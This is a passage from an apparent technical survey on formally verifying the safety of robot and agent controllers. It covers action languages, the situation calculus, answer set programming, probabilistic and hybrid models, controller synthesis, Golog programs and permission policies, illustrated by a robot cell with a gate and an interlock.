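The proof relies on the axioms treating all items alike. A warehouse with item 17 at the dock behaves like one with item 9,304 there, so the two situations can share one abstract state. With two storage locations and a dock, there are only eight patterns of free and occupied places. Some properties refer to the same item at different steps, so the abstraction must also track which items remain. It does this with a finite set of names, which it can reuse after items leave. The result is a finite transition system that satisfies exactly the same formulas as the infinite one.

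These formulas belong to a temporal language in which "φ is always true" describes the largest set of situations where φ is true and every possible action leads to a situation in the set. The persistence condition uses the same idea, but on a finite system the calculation is certain to end. It starts with all states that satisfy φ and repeatedly removes any state from which an action leads out of the set, until no such state remains.

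In the warehouse, one can verify that an item at the dock can always leave in the next step. A storage location cannot always be cleared in one step, since every place may be full, but two steps are always enough because the robot can ship the item at the dock first. The language cannot express that an item may return after leaving, because it can track an object only while some fluent is true of it.

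De Giacomo and colleagues show that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, which means that an algorithm can always solve it in exponential time, but no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. The result also covers theories with an incomplete description of the initial situation. If that description is bounded, one can use verification to check whether the theory stays within a given bound.

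One way to make a theory bounded is to treat any action that would exceed the limit as impossible. This is reasonable only if the real system also prevents those actions, as a phone does when it blocks new photos because its memory is full. Another way is to let facts expire unless something renews them. This suits a robot's memory of where it last saw an object, but not whether its arm is running, because the arm can keep running after that fact expires.

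Without a bound, no algorithm can decide for every system whether an unsafe state is reachable. The situation calculus can describe a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with an unlimited tape, using fluents for the symbol in each cell of the tape. Only finitely many cells contain symbols at any moment, but their number can grow without limit. If the machine's halting state counts as unsafe, proving safety means proving that the machine never halts, and Turing showed that no algorithm can decide this for all machines. A search will eventually find an unsafe state if one is reachable, but otherwise it may run forever.

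Some unbounded systems can still be proved safe, even though undecidability rules out a single procedure that always succeeds. The library, for example, can acquire any number of books, yet the proof that identification numbers stay unique takes only a few lines.

Recent work on progression, which updates the description of the current situation after each action, has identified further manageable cases. *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression* covers three classes of action. The simplest, local-effect actions, change only the objects they name. For all three classes, under reasonable assumptions, the description grows only polynomially when an action occurs, and only linearly for local-effect actions. If the description uses at most two variables, or consists of statements about all objects with no function symbols other than constants, the updated description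 has the same form, so questions about the current situation remain decidable.

These results could make it practical to compute a persistence condition once and test it after every action, if the condition belongs to the same restricted language. They do not determine whether a system is safe in all future situations. The limits on growth apply to one action at a time, so the description may still become very large over a long history.

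## Unknown facts, uncertain outcomes and continuous time

Suppose nobody has tested the cell's interlock for a month, so it is not known whether it works. The gate is closed, the arm is stopped, and the plan is start, then openGate. Opening the gate stops the arm if the interlock works, but if it is broken, the visitor enters while the arm is running.

With awareness axioms for Intact, the answer set program for this plan has two answer sets, one for each case. A single answer set with an unsafe state is enough to report a hazard, but the plan is safe only if every answer set is free of unsafe states. To check this, one fixes the actions, uses the solver to search for an answer set with an unsafe state, and accepts the plan only if none exists.

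Finding a safe plan is harder than checking one. If the solver chooses the actions subject to the constraint ":- unsafe(T)", it also chooses the unknown facts, so it can return a plan that is safe only if those facts hold. For example, one solution is start, openGate, together with the assumption that the interlock is intact.

### Plans that work whatever the facts

A conformant plan is a fixed sequence of actions that reaches its goal from every possible initial state. The sequence start, stop, openGate is a conformant plan for running the arm and then letting someone in safely, because the stop button works whether or not the interlock does.

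Some problems have no conformant plan. *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* (Tu, Son and Baral, 2006) describes a security robot that must make sure a window is locked. The robot knows that the window is not open, but not whether it is locked or closed but unlocked. Flipping the lock switches between these two states, so no number of flips works in both cases. The robot needs a conditional plan that checks the window and flips the lock only if the window is unlocked.

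Checking the window is a sensing action, which changes what the robot knows but not the world. Lobo and colleagues extend A with laws for such actions. In the cell, one could write

    testInterlock causes to know Intact

They represent knowledge as the set of states that the agent could be in. Before the test, this set contains one state with an intact interlock and one with a broken interlock. After the test, only one remains. Which one is unknown at planning time, so the plan needs a branch for each. Some sensing actions reveal nothing under certain conditions. For example, one of Lobo and colleagues' agents learns whether a door is open by looking, but only if it is facing the door, so its plan needs a third branch.

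Lobo and colleagues assume that the agent's knowledge is always correct and that only its own actions, such as tossing a coin, can make it lose knowledge. Neither assumption is safe for the cell, because a faulty test can report a broken interlock as intact, and the interlock can break a minute after passing the test. If the description includes breakInterlock as an exogenous action, the set of possible states grows again at the next step, so the plan can't rely on an old result.

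Unknown facts also make planning more complex. Deciding whether a plan of limited length exists is NP-complete with complete information and Σ₂P-complete with incomplete information. Researchers believe that Σ₂P-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

Tu and colleagues avoid this cost with an approximation. Instead of a set of possible states, they keep a single set of literals that the agent knows to be true. After each action, they add the effects that certainly occur and remove every literal that might have changed. For start, openGate, the set changes as follows:

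| After | What the agent knows |
|---|---|
| the initial state | ¬Open, ¬Running |
| start | ¬Open, Running |
| openGate | Open |

Opening the gate might stop the arm, so Running is removed from the set. The agent no longer knows whether the arm is running, so the plan fails the check. For the plan start, stop, openGate, the final set is {Open, ¬Running}, so the plan passes.

Tu and colleagues prove that the approximation is sound, which means that whatever it counts as known is true in every possible state. Finding a conditional plan of limited size then becomes NP-complete again. But the approximation is incomplete because it cannot reason by cases. Suppose that the stop button uses an electric brake when the mains supply is on and a spring brake when it is off:

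    stop causes ¬Running if Mains
    stop causes ¬Running if ¬Mains

The button stops the arm whether the mains supply is on or off. But if nobody knows which it is, neither condition is known to be true, and the approximation cannot establish that the arm stops.

When the approximation is used to approve plans, its errors are false alarms. Using it to search only for accidents known to occur is dangerous, because the search would miss the sequence start, openGate, after which it is unknown whether the arm is running. A safety check therefore has to treat "unknown" as "possibly unsafe".

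*Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* describes PSIPLAN, a planner that keeps conformant planning complete without this extra complexity. This requires that actions have no conditional effects, which excludes even "start causes Running if ¬Open".

### Working back to a fault

Sometimes an unexpected observation reveals that something has broken. Balduccini and Gelfond describe an agent that operates an electrical circuit. Closing one switch activates a relay, which closes a second switch and so lights a bulb. The bulb can break on its own, or a power surge can damage the relay, and also the bulb if it is unprotected.

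The agent closes the first switch and the bulb stays dark. Its record of past actions and observations fits the action description, but it no longer does once the agent adds the new observation, so the answer set program has no solution. Balduccini and Gelfond call this a symptom. To explain it, they let the solver insert exogenous actions that nobody observed, where n is the current time:

    {occurs(A,T) : exogenous(A)} :- T = 0..n-1.

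Each answer set is now a candidate diagnosis. If the bulb has surge protection, there are three: the bulb broke, a surge damaged the relay, or both happened. Balduccini and Gelfond describe this search as "planning in the past". Further rules can exclude events unrelated to the symptom or limit how many events the solver may assume.

The agent then tests the components that would be faulty if the candidate were correct. Suppose the bulb is unprotected and the first candidate is a surge, which would have damaged both the relay and the bulb. If the relay turns out to work, the agent records that fact and runs the solver again, and in the new candidate only the bulb is faulty.

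Even a diagnosis that passes its tests can be wrong. In another case, the agent finds that the bulb is broken and replaces it, but the new bulb stays dark because a surge damaged the relay as well as the first bulb. The agent has to repair the relay too. If every candidate diagnosis fails its tests, Balduccini and Gelfond advise looking for an error in the model.

The method assumes that the agent observes correctly, that it can test every component, and that no new faults interrupt its tests and repairs. It also can't explain a part that fails only now and then, because the language has no actions with uncertain results.

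After a diagnosis, a search for accidents should start from the state the diagnosis describes, or from each candidate state if several diagnoses remain possible. With a broken interlock, an accident in the cell is two steps away instead of three. But a diagnosis requires a symptom, and a broken interlock causes none until someone opens the gate while the arm is running. Protective devices like this one need regular tests even when everything seems to work, because the first symptom of a fault may be an accident.

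### Uncertain outcomes and their probabilities

A stop button can be unreliable in two ways. Its relay may be worn, in which case pressing it three times is no better than pressing it once. An unknown fluent for the relay describes this case. Alternatively, each press may have its own chance of failing, so more presses help. The law "stop may cause ¬Running" in C describes this second case. A yes-or-no analysis gives the same answer for both, that the arm may still be running after three presses.

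Gelfond and Lifschitz suggest thinking of an action with several possible results as two steps, in which something first selects one of the ways to carry out the action and the action then has a definite result. The language pBC+, which Lee and Wang (2018), in *A Probabilistic Extension of Action Language BC+*, introduced, gives this selection a probability:

    caused Works = {true: 0.9, false: 0.1}
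    caused ¬Running after stop ∧ Works

Works receives a new random value at every step. Another kind of declaration sets a random value once, at the start, which suits the worn relay. If the relay is worn with probability 0.1 and a worn relay never works, the chance that the arm is still running after three presses is 0.1, compared with 0.001 if each press fails independently with probability 0.1.

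Lee and Wang translate these descriptions into answer set programs with weighted rules. An outcome with probability p has weight ln p, so adding the weights along a path is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. In one of their examples, a fluent is initially true with probability 0.6, and an action changes it with probability 0.8. The probability that the fluent starts true and stays true while the action occurs twice is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024.

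The solver can also look for the actions most likely to reach a goal. In a variant of the Yale shooting problem with two turkeys, a shot kills the slim one with probability 0.6 and the fat one with probability 0.9. Once one turkey is dead, the other is alert, and the probability of killing it falls to 0.3 for the slim one or 0.7 for the fat one. The best plan for killing both is to shoot the slim turkey first, which succeeds with probability 0.42, compared with 0.27 for the other order. With an unsafe state as the goal, the same query finds the sequence of actions most likely to lead to it.

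Probabilities help when an accident is possible but may be rare enough to accept. A search for reachable states does not distinguish an interlock that fails once a century from one that fails every day. If an interlock breaks with probability 0.001 at each step, the chance that it is broken after 1,000 steps without a repair is about 63%. Testing it every 100 steps, and repairing it if it is broken, keeps that chance below 10%.

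Probabilities can also rank diagnoses. Lee and Wang describe a robot that tries to pick up a book, go to another room and put the book down, but then sees that the book is not there. Picking up fails with probability 0.3, the robot drops a book it is holding with probability 0.2, and entering a room fails with probability 0.1. The most probable explanation is that the robot never picked up the book. If the robot remembers holding the book, the most probable explanation is that it dropped the book. If it also finds that it is still in the first room, it must have failed to enter the second.

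The drawback is that modelers must assign a probability to every uncertainty, including facts about which nobody has any information. Lee and Wang give the unknown initial facts in the turkey example a probability of one half. If someone then shoots and kills the slim turkey, the probability that the fat one was alive at the start is two thirds. If they had started with one tenth, the same evidence would give about 18%. Lee and Wang expect that modelers will often have to estimate the probabilities of faults from records of past behaviour.

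Three other assumptions matter for a safety check:

- **Actions:** pBC+ treats all choices of action as equally likely. With the cell's five actions and the option of doing nothing, a visitor would open the gate in one step out of six. The probability of an accident is therefore meaningful only for a given sequence of actions, or if the modeller gives the visitor's behaviour a probability of its own.
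- **Independence:** Random values are independent unless the description connects them. If a relay and its backup each fail with probability 0.01, the chance that both fail is 0.0001. If one surge can destroy both, the description needs a single random value for the surge.
- **Executability:** Every action must be possible in every state, and only one can occur at a time. The lock has to become a condition on the effect of openGate, and the hazard of a simultaneous start and opening is left out.

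*Elaboration Tolerant Representation of Markov Decision Process* (2019) adds rewards to pBC+, so users can look for the behaviour with the best average result. Even if a designer gives accidents a large negative reward, that behaviour may still carry a small risk of injury in exchange for more output.

### What happens between two states

So far, the arm has been either running or stopped, and each action has led directly from one state to the next. Gelfond and Lifschitz make no assumptions about the values of fluents while an action is being carried out. A safety check therefore cannot detect a hazard that begins and ends within a single step.

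Lee, Loney and Meng (2017), in *Representing Hybrid Automata by Action Language Modulo Theories*, give an example with a car that drives from (0, 0) to (13, 0). There is a round pillar of radius 3 at (9, 0), so the car is safe where

(x − 9)² + y² > 9.

The left side is 81 at the start and 16 at the end, so both states are safe. But at (8, 0) it is 1. The car would have to drive through the pillar, which blocks its path from x = 6 to x = 12.

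Checking only the endpoints of a step is enough to show that the whole step is safe if the car moves in a straight line and the safe region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points. A rectangular parking area is convex, but the space around a pillar is not.

Lee and colleagues extend C+ with differential equations for the car's motion and a law, "always_t", that requires a condition to be true at every moment of a step. With this law, their system found three-step and five-step routes around the pillars, but no one-step route. Without it, the system returned an impossible route through a pillar.

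A search for collisions has to leave out such laws and let the solver choose how long each step lasts. If the car moves one unit per second, a step of 13 seconds ends safely at (13, 0), but a step of 6 seconds ends at the edge of the pillar. The collision is then an unsafe state at the end of a step, so the search can find it.

No algorithm can solve all formulas that describe such motion, so the solver, dReal, uses a small numerical tolerance. When it finds no solution, none exists, but a solution it does report may exist only for slightly different numbers. In a search for collisions, the tolerance can therefore cause false alarms, but it cannot cause the solver to miss a collision within the chosen number of steps.

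*Towards Answer Set Programming Based Architectures for Intelligent Agents* (Chintabathina, 2010) describes in detail the language H, a different extension of AL. In H, each state lasts from a start time to an end time, and a fluent's value can be a function of time, called a process. In one example, an agent holds a brick 500 metres above the ground, drops it at time 5 and catches it at time 8. In the state between these actions, the brick's height is 500 − 4.9(T − 5)², which falls from 500 to 455.9 metres.

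Processes make it possible to drop a simplification in the interlock law, "¬Running if Open", which stops the arm in the same step in which the gate opens. A real arm needs time to slow down. Suppose it moves at 2 metres per second and loses 4 metres per second of speed every second. In H, one could write

    speed = λT. max(0, 2 − 4(T − T₀)) if Open, openedAt = T₀

where "λT" marks a function of the time T. The arm keeps moving for half a second after the gate opens. A visitor who walks at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the gate has to be at least that far outside the arm's reach. The simpler model gives no hint of this requirement.

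H also has triggers, which make an action occur as soon as a condition is true. They suit automatic devices, such as a relief valve that opens at a certain pressure. However, H does not accept differential equations, so the modeler has to work out the function for each process. Lee and colleagues also point out that H cannot require a condition to hold throughout a state. *Hybrid Temporal Situation Calculus* (2018) adds state evolution axioms to the situation calculus, which describe how fluents change while no action occurs, and shows that a form of regression still works.

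### Solvers with numerical constraints

An ordinary answer set solver would have to ground a rule about speed for every possible speed and time. Constraint answer set programming avoids this by leaving the numbers to a separate solver. Chintabathina translates H into programs of this kind and proves the translation correct. *Planning and Scheduling in Hybrid Domains Using Answer Set Programming* (2013) applies the approach to planning with EZCSP, a solver that works in three stages:

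1. An answer set solver finds a candidate, which includes a list of numerical constraints, such as "refuelling ends 12.5 time units after it starts".
2. A numerical solver looks for values that satisfy the list.
3. If there are none, the first solver produces another candidate.

*CASP Solutions for Planning in Hybrid Domains* (Balduccini, Magazzeni and colleagues, 2017) uses EZCSP to plan for a generator that must run for 100 time units and needs refuelling during that time. The translation enforces conditions such as "the fuel level is below the tank's capacity" only at the beginning and end of each state. In one case, the solver returned a plan that meets this condition at those moments, but the tank overflows 6.25 time units into refuelling.

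VAL, a separate program that calculates what happens within each state, rejected the plan. Balduccini and colleagues propose using VAL's report to add constraints at moments during the overflow and then running the solver again.

This works for planning because VAL checks every plan before anyone uses it, but it does not work when searching for accidents. A search that tests for an overflow only at the boundaries of states may find nothing, and then VAL has no plan to check.

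Checking only the boundaries is also much faster. In 2017, with a ten-minute limit per problem, EZCSP solved the generator problem with up to seven refuelling tanks and a realistic law for fuel flow. The solver dReal, which can check the moments between boundaries, solved only the one-tank version, even with a simpler law.

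## Blocking unsafe actions and building safe controllers

When a check finds a path to an unsafe state, the designers can make the system refuse the action that completes it. In the situation calculus, they can treat the safety condition as a qualification constraint and add its regression to the action's precondition axiom. If Φ is the old precondition of an action A and Safe is the safety condition, the new axiom is

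    Poss(A, s) ↔ Φ(s) ∧ R[Safe(do(A, s))]

where R[…] is the result of regressing the formula through A. The action is now possible only if it was possible before and its outcome is safe.

De Giacomo and colleagues use this construction to keep a theory bounded. The phone with limited memory must always hold fewer than b photos, so under the new theory it can take a photo only when it holds fewer than b − 1. They prove that the new theory stays within the bound if the initial situation does.

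The same proof works for any safety condition that can be regressed. S₀ is safe by assumption. If an action is possible in some executable situation, the new axiom guarantees that the next situation is safe. By induction, every executable situation is safe. The proof doesn't require a stronger invariant, because the new axioms already contain the induction step.

For the cell, this gives the controller's rule about start and the lock's condition on openGate. Programmers can build the rule into the controller, but the condition restricts visitors, so it holds only if someone installs a lock.

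Blocking can also leave a system with nothing to do. If a phone's storage is full and it cannot delete photos, it can never take another one. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore advise including actions that free up space, so that an agent can plan to delete a photo first. A robot arm at rest can safely do nothing, but an aircraft in flight keeps moving even if its controller blocks every action.

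### Blocking an action because of what may follow

If visitors can open the gate at any time, the controller may have to block start even when the gate is closed. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise (2012), in *On Supervising Agents in Situation-Determined ConGolog*, compare this to babysitting. A babysitter who cannot keep a child clean in a muddy garden may have to keep the child indoors, although there is nothing wrong with going out in itself.

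A supervisor must block a controllable action if some sequence of uncontrollable actions could follow it and violate the requirement. In one example, an agent picks up objects, uses them and discards them. If an object breaks during use, the agent repairs it. The requirement is that no object breaks more than once, but the supervisor cannot control breakage, so it must make the agent discard each object right after repairing it.

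There is always exactly one maximally permissive supervisor, which blocks no more than necessary. It permits every run permitted by at least one supervisor that guarantees the requirement, and this combination still guarantees the requirement. Even this supervisor may have to stop the agent from acting at all, if the agent's only possible first action can lead to a forbidden event that nobody can prevent.

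### Computing the safe region

The repeated removal used to check whether a condition always holds in a finite system can also find the states a controller must avoid. The calculation again starts with all safe states, but it removes a state only if the environment can force the system out of the set from there. The remaining states form the safe region, and the controller may take any action that keeps the system inside it.

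Take the cell with an interlock that can break. The environment can open the gate, close it or break the interlock, while the robot can only start and stop the arm. Of the seven states, six are safe. The result depends on how many events can occur before the robot replies:

| Gate | Arm | Interlock | Several events before a reply | One event before each reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | stopped | intact | stays | stays |
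| closed | running | intact | removed in round 2 | stays |
| closed | running | broken | removed in round 1 | removed in round 1 |
| closed | stopped | broken | stays | stays |
| open | stopped | intact | stays | stays |
| open | stopped | broken | stays | stays |

Suppose first that several events can occur before the robot replies. If the arm is running and the interlock is broken, opening the gate causes an accident, so round 1 removes that state and leaves five. If the arm is running and the interlock is intact, the interlock may break, which leads to the state just removed, so round 2 removes this state too. In the remaining four states the arm is stopped and no event can start it, so the robot can keep the cell safe, but only by never running the arm.

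Now suppose the robot detects each event and responds before the next one. If the interlock breaks while the arm is running, the robot can stop the arm before anyone opens the gate. If someone opens the gate while the interlock is intact, the interlock stops the arm. Five states remain, and the robot may run the arm as long as the interlock is intact.

*GenSys* (2021) describes a tool for computing such regions and proves that the states left after i rounds are exactly those from which the controller can stay safe for at least i steps. On a finite graph, the calculation takes time proportional to the graph's size, according to *Learning-Based Synthesis of Safety Controllers* (2019), but on an infinite graph it may never end.

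The region also depends on who moves next. The table lists states in which the environment moves next. In *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023), the controller moves first, and a state stays in the set if the controller has a safe move after which every environment move leads back into the set. All six safe states of the cell then stay, because a robot with a running arm and a broken interlock can press stop before the environment moves.

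### How timing assumptions decide the result

Both columns of the table describe the same machine, and only the timing assumption determines whether the arm can do any work. An overly cautious assumption makes the controller useless, but relaxing it too far means the arm can injure a visitor even though the proof is correct.

The designers need to know how quickly the robot detects a failure and how quickly the arm stops to justify the more generous assumption. If a self-test checks the interlock once a second and the arm takes half a second to stop, the arm may still be moving almost a second and a half after the interlock breaks. A visitor who opens the gate in that time makes a second move before the robot's reply takes effect.

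Without a self-test, a broken interlock goes undetected until someone opens the gate. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) handles limited observation by applying repeated removal to the controller's memories instead of the system's states. A robot that cannot distinguish a broken interlock from an intact one has the same memory in both cases. Running the arm is unsafe when the interlock is broken, so the robot is not allowed to run it in either case.

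Treating "stop" as instantaneous is another timing assumption. In *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*, the controller usually starts an activity and the environment ends it. If we describe braking this way, a visitor can open the gate while the arm is still slowing down. The robot is then never allowed to run the arm unless the description also limits how long braking takes and how soon the gate can open.

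In *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, Baral, Eiter and colleagues (2004) propose a weaker guarantee for environments that can act at any time. An agent k-maintains a condition if it can restore the condition within k steps whenever the environment leaves it alone for that long. In their example, objects arrive in one buffer, and the agent moves them to a second buffer and processes them there. Both buffers hold up to three objects. The agent cannot guarantee that the first buffer will ever be empty, because new objects may keep arriving. But six undisturbed steps are always enough to empty it, because even if both buffers are full, the agent can process three objects and then move the other three.

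Baral and colleagues can construct such a controller in polynomial time if all the states are listed individually. If fluents describe the states, the problem is EXPTIME-complete.

This guarantee suits an inbox or a database, where a temporary violation does little harm, but it is not enough for the cell. The robot 1-maintains the condition that the gate is not open while the arm is running, because it can always press stop. By then, however, a visitor may already have walked in.

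### Golog and ConGolog

A controller usually has a job to do as well as dangers to avoid. Golog, which Levesque and colleagues introduced in 1997, is a language for writing controllers on top of a basic action theory. Its programs combine actions with these constructs:

| Construct | Meaning |
|---|---|
| φ? | test that φ is true |
| δ₁; δ₂ | do δ₁, then δ₂ |
| δ₁ \| δ₂ | do one or the other |
| δ* | repeat δ any number of times |
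| πx. δ | choose an object x, then do δ |

A Golog program, unlike an ordinary program, can leave choices open. An interpreter uses the action theory to predict the results of each choice and can look ahead for choices that let the program finish.

ConGolog adds concurrent programs, written δ₁ ‖ δ₂, whose steps can alternate in any order. According to *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, it also supports priorities, interrupts and exogenous actions. One can therefore write the controller and its surroundings as a single program:

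    (¬Open?; start; stop)* ‖ (openGate | closeGate | breakInterlock)*

Two relations define what a ConGolog program does. Trans(δ, s, δ′, s′) means that one step of program δ in situation s can lead to situation s′ with program δ′ remaining. Final(δ, s) means that δ may end in s. A safety check of the controller has to follow these steps and track both the state of the cell and the remaining program.

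When the interlock can break, the cell has four three-step accidents, two of which end with someone pressing start while the gate is open. The test ¬Open? excludes these two only if nothing can happen between the test and the start. In the original ConGolog, a test is a step of its own, so a visitor can open the gate after the controller has tested it and before the arm starts, and all four accidents remain possible. In the version that De Giacomo and colleagues use for supervision, a test and the action after it form a single step, which leaves only the two accidents that end with openGate. This version is accurate only if the real controller checks the gate and starts the arm with no gap between them.

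An interpreter that looks for one successful run would also treat the visitor's choices as its own. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) distinguishes the agent's choices, called "angelic" because the agent can pick whichever helps, from the environment's reactions, called "devilish" because a strategy has to succeed whatever they are.

### Verifying programs and synthesizing policies

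Researchers first proved properties of Golog programs by hand, and in 2008 Claßen and Lakemeyer automated such proofs with a system that might never finish. Later work found restrictions that make verification decidable. Hofmann and Claßen (2025), in *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments*, rely on three:

- Formulas belong to a fragment of first-order logic with only two variables, plus counting, as in "at most three boxes".
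- The rules that determine which objects an action affects do not depend on each other in a circle.
- The program names the objects of each action, so π can choose only from a finite list.

If any one of the three is dropped, the problem becomes undecidable. (Bounded theories offer another way to make it decidable.)

Hofmann and Claßen synthesize a controller rather than verify an existing one. Given a Golog program with open choices and a goal in LTLf, a temporal logic for finite runs, they compute a policy that achieves the goal whatever the environment does. At each point, the policy offers a set of actions that must include everything the environment could currently do, and the environment picks one, so several events can occur in a row. Under these rules, no safe policy for the cell with the fallible interlock would ever run the arm.

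The method turns the problem into a finite game. Each game state records a class of possible worlds in which the relevant formulas have the same truth values, the effects of the actions so far, the remaining program, and what the goal still requires. An algorithm then works backward from acceptable final states to find a policy. The policy needs to reach its goal only if the environment eventually stops acting.

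Hofmann and Claßen tested the method on two robots. One collects dirty dishes from several rooms while people keep leaving more. The other moves boxes between shelves and might drop one, which breaks any fragile contents unless the robot has added bubble wrap. The robot does not know how many objects a box contains or which are fragile, so to guarantee that the contents arrive intact, it has to add bubble wrap before picking up the box.

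| Robot | Problem | States in the game | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes | 1 room, 1 dish | 22 | 2.6 s |
| Dishes | 1 room, 2 dishes | 150 | 155 s |
| Dishes | 3 rooms, 1 dish | 483 | 1,886 s |
| Dishes | 2 rooms, 2 dishes | unfinished | over 2 hours |
| Boxes | 1 box | 162 | 11.8 s |
| Boxes | 2 boxes | 7,584 | 13,329 s |
| Boxes | 3 boxes | unfinished | over 4 hours |

These problems are tiny, although the policy for a box works for any number of objects inside it. Hofmann and Claßen attribute much of the computation to the program going through every order in which the robot could handle the boxes, even though it has to treat them all in the same way. They suggest detecting such symmetries in future work.

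The two programs also make different assumptions about when the environment can act. People can leave a dirty dish at any time, because their actions run concurrently with the robot's. But the program for the boxes allows a drop only between picking up a box and moving it, so the robot cannot drop a box on the way to the other shelf. This restriction does not matter if the bubble wrap is already inside, but in another domain it could leave a possible accident out of the model.

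*LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) assumes that the agent and the environment take strict turns, with exactly one environment reaction after each action. Reactions that the model does not allow lead to a special error state. A policy computed this way may let the arm run, but someone has to show that the real environment follows the same turn order.

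### Golog programs in answer set programming

One can check a given controller for a limited number of steps by adding its program to the answer set program for the cell. *Efficiently Implementing GOLOG with Answer Set Programming* (Ryan, 2014) compares three ways of doing this for domains described in B. An earlier encoding by Son and colleagues covers every possible pair of start and end times for each part of the program, so the grounded program can grow with the square of the number of steps, or with the cube for nested loops. Ryan's fastest encoding compiles the Golog program into a finite-state machine, so the rules need only record the machine's current state.

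The controller for the cell needs two machine states, "idle" and "busy":

    control(idle,0).
    control(busy,T+1) :- control(idle,T), occurs(start,T), -open(T).
    control(idle,T+1) :- control(busy,T), occurs(stop,T).
    control(Q,T+1) :- control(Q,T), not occurs(start,T),
                      not occurs(stop,T), T < n.
    :- occurs(start,T), not control(busy,T+1).
    :- occurs(stop,T), not control(idle,T+1).

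The fourth rule lets visitors act while the controller waits. It is an addition to Ryan's encoding, which does not cover concurrency. The two constraints remove any run in which the controller departs from its program. With horizon 3, a search for an unsafe state now finds two accidents instead of four, because under these rules the controller tests the gate and starts the arm in the same step.

In Ryan's tests, with plans of up to 100 steps, the finite-state machine was about a hundred times as fast as the original encoding. The actions had no effects, so the tests measured only the time taken to follow the program.

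Ryan uses Golog programs to speed up planning by excluding unpromising plans. In a safety check, such a program is appropriate only if the real controller follows it. Otherwise it excludes accidents that could really happen from the search, just as a planner's heuristics would.

### Checking reactive policies

Many controllers combine simple rules for choosing the next target with a planner that works out how to get there. *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages* (Saribatur and Eiter, 2016) shows how to check such policies for systems described in action languages like C. In its example, a robot without a memory searches a grid of nine squares for a missing person, always going to the farthest point it can see and reach. In some layouts it finds the person, but in others it can go back and forth between two corners forever. Every plan reaches its target, so finding this fault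 requires checking the policy as a whole.

Saribatur and Eiter keep the graph small by grouping states that are equivalent for the policy. For example, if a policy for stacking blocks doesn't depend on their labels, 24 arrangements of four blocks become the single state "one stack of one block and one stack of three". Each arrow in the new graph stands for a whole plan. Checking whether the policy always reaches its goal is in PSPACE, as is checking reachability in A or B.

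Grouping states can create false paths, because one state in a group may be reachable while only a different state in that group leads to the next group. Saribatur and Eiter therefore require that every state in the later group can be reached from some state in the earlier one, which makes it possible to trace any failure back to a real path. But grouping can also lose real paths, because the planner has to find a plan that works for every state in a group. The policy may therefore still have a failure even if the check finds none.

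Checking safety instead of progress toward a goal raises a further problem, because an arrow that stands for a whole plan leaves out the states in between. It does not show whether the robot passed in front of a running arm on its way to the target. The abstract actions of Banihashemi and colleagues have the same limitation. In their delivery example, the action "deliver" stands for a ConGolog program that unloads the shipment and then gets a signature. Their method guarantees that if this program can run at the detailed level, even with exogenous actions mixed in, then "deliver" is possible in the abstract model. But the two models have to agree only before and after the program runs, so a safety check must also examine the detailed steps within it.

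A robot may also have to abandon a plan halfway because its surroundings have changed. Saribatur, Baral and Eiter extend the method to such cases in *Reactive Maintenance Policies over Equalized States in Dynamic Environments*. They check whether a policy can maintain its goal when the environment stops interfering for a time, so this guarantee also allows the condition to fail temporarily.

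## Separating what is possible from what is permitted

If the controller refuses to start the arm while the gate is open, starting is impossible in that state. But many safety rules are only instructions. A sign may forbid technicians to press the start button while the gate is open, yet the button still works. The two cases need different statements:

    impossible start if Open
    ¬permitted(start) if Open

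An "impossible" statement removes an arrow from the transition system, while a "¬permitted" statement leaves the arrow in place and marks it as forbidden.

Writing the sign's rule as an impossibility hides accidents, just as writing a requirement as a static law does. It also misleads anyone who investigates afterward. Suppose the log shows that someone opened the gate at nine and someone started the arm at ten. If starting with the gate open is impossible, no path fits the log, and a diagnosis program could conclude that someone closed the gate in between, unseen. If starting is only forbidden, the log makes sense and one rule identifies the violation:

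    violation(A,T) :- occurs(A,T), -permitted(A,T).

A search for unsafe states that ignores permissions shows what can happen, and adding the constraint ":- violation(A,T)." limits the search to cases where everyone obeys the policy. In a cell with no lock or interlock, the restricted search still finds that start followed by openGate causes an accident without breaking any rule. The policy therefore also needs "¬permitted(openGate) if Running". With both prohibitions, the cell stays safe if everyone obeys and only one action happens at a time.

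### Permissions and obligations in AOPL

Gelfond and Lobo designed the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL) in 2008. An AOPL policy uses the fluents and actions of the action description it accompanies. Authorization rules specify when an action is permitted or not permitted. Obligation rules specify when an agent must perform an action, as in obl(stop), or refrain from it, as in obl(¬stop).

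Strict rules have no exceptions. Defeasible rules have a label and the word "normally", and they give way to any strict rule that contradicts them. The author can state which of two defeasible rules prevails.

Suppose the arm has pinned someone, rescuers have come in through the gate, and only running the arm can free the person. The policy might be

    d1: normally ¬permitted(start) if Open
    d2: normally permitted(start) if Trapped
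    prefer(d2, d1)

which becomes the answer set program

    -permitted(start,T) :- open(T), not ab(d1,T), not permitted(start,T).
    permitted(start,T) :- trapped(T), not ab(d2,T), not -permitted(start,T).
    ab(d1,T) :- trapped(T).

The atom "ab(d1,T)" means that d1 has an exception at time T. When someone is trapped, it switches off the ban, so starting is permitted. Without the preference, the ban and the permission can each block the other, and the program has two answer sets when the gate is open and someone is trapped:

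| Gate | Someone trapped | Starting, without the preference | Starting, with the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | no | no rule applies | no rule applies |
| closed | yes | permitted | permitted |
| open | no | forbidden | forbidden |
| open | yes | permitted in one answer set, forbidden in the other | permitted |

An action is strongly compliant if the policy permits it and weakly compliant if the policy does not forbid it. Starting the arm with the gate closed and nobody trapped is only weakly compliant, because the policy neither permits nor forbids it. Weak compliance is a risky standard for a controller, because a policy forbids an action only if every answer set forbids it. Without the preference, for example, starting the arm among the rescuers is weakly compliant.

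The start can be dangerous even when it is permitted. A search limited to permitted actions will still find that the rescue can lead to the unsafe state, and the designers have to decide whether to accept that risk.

### Finding faults in a policy

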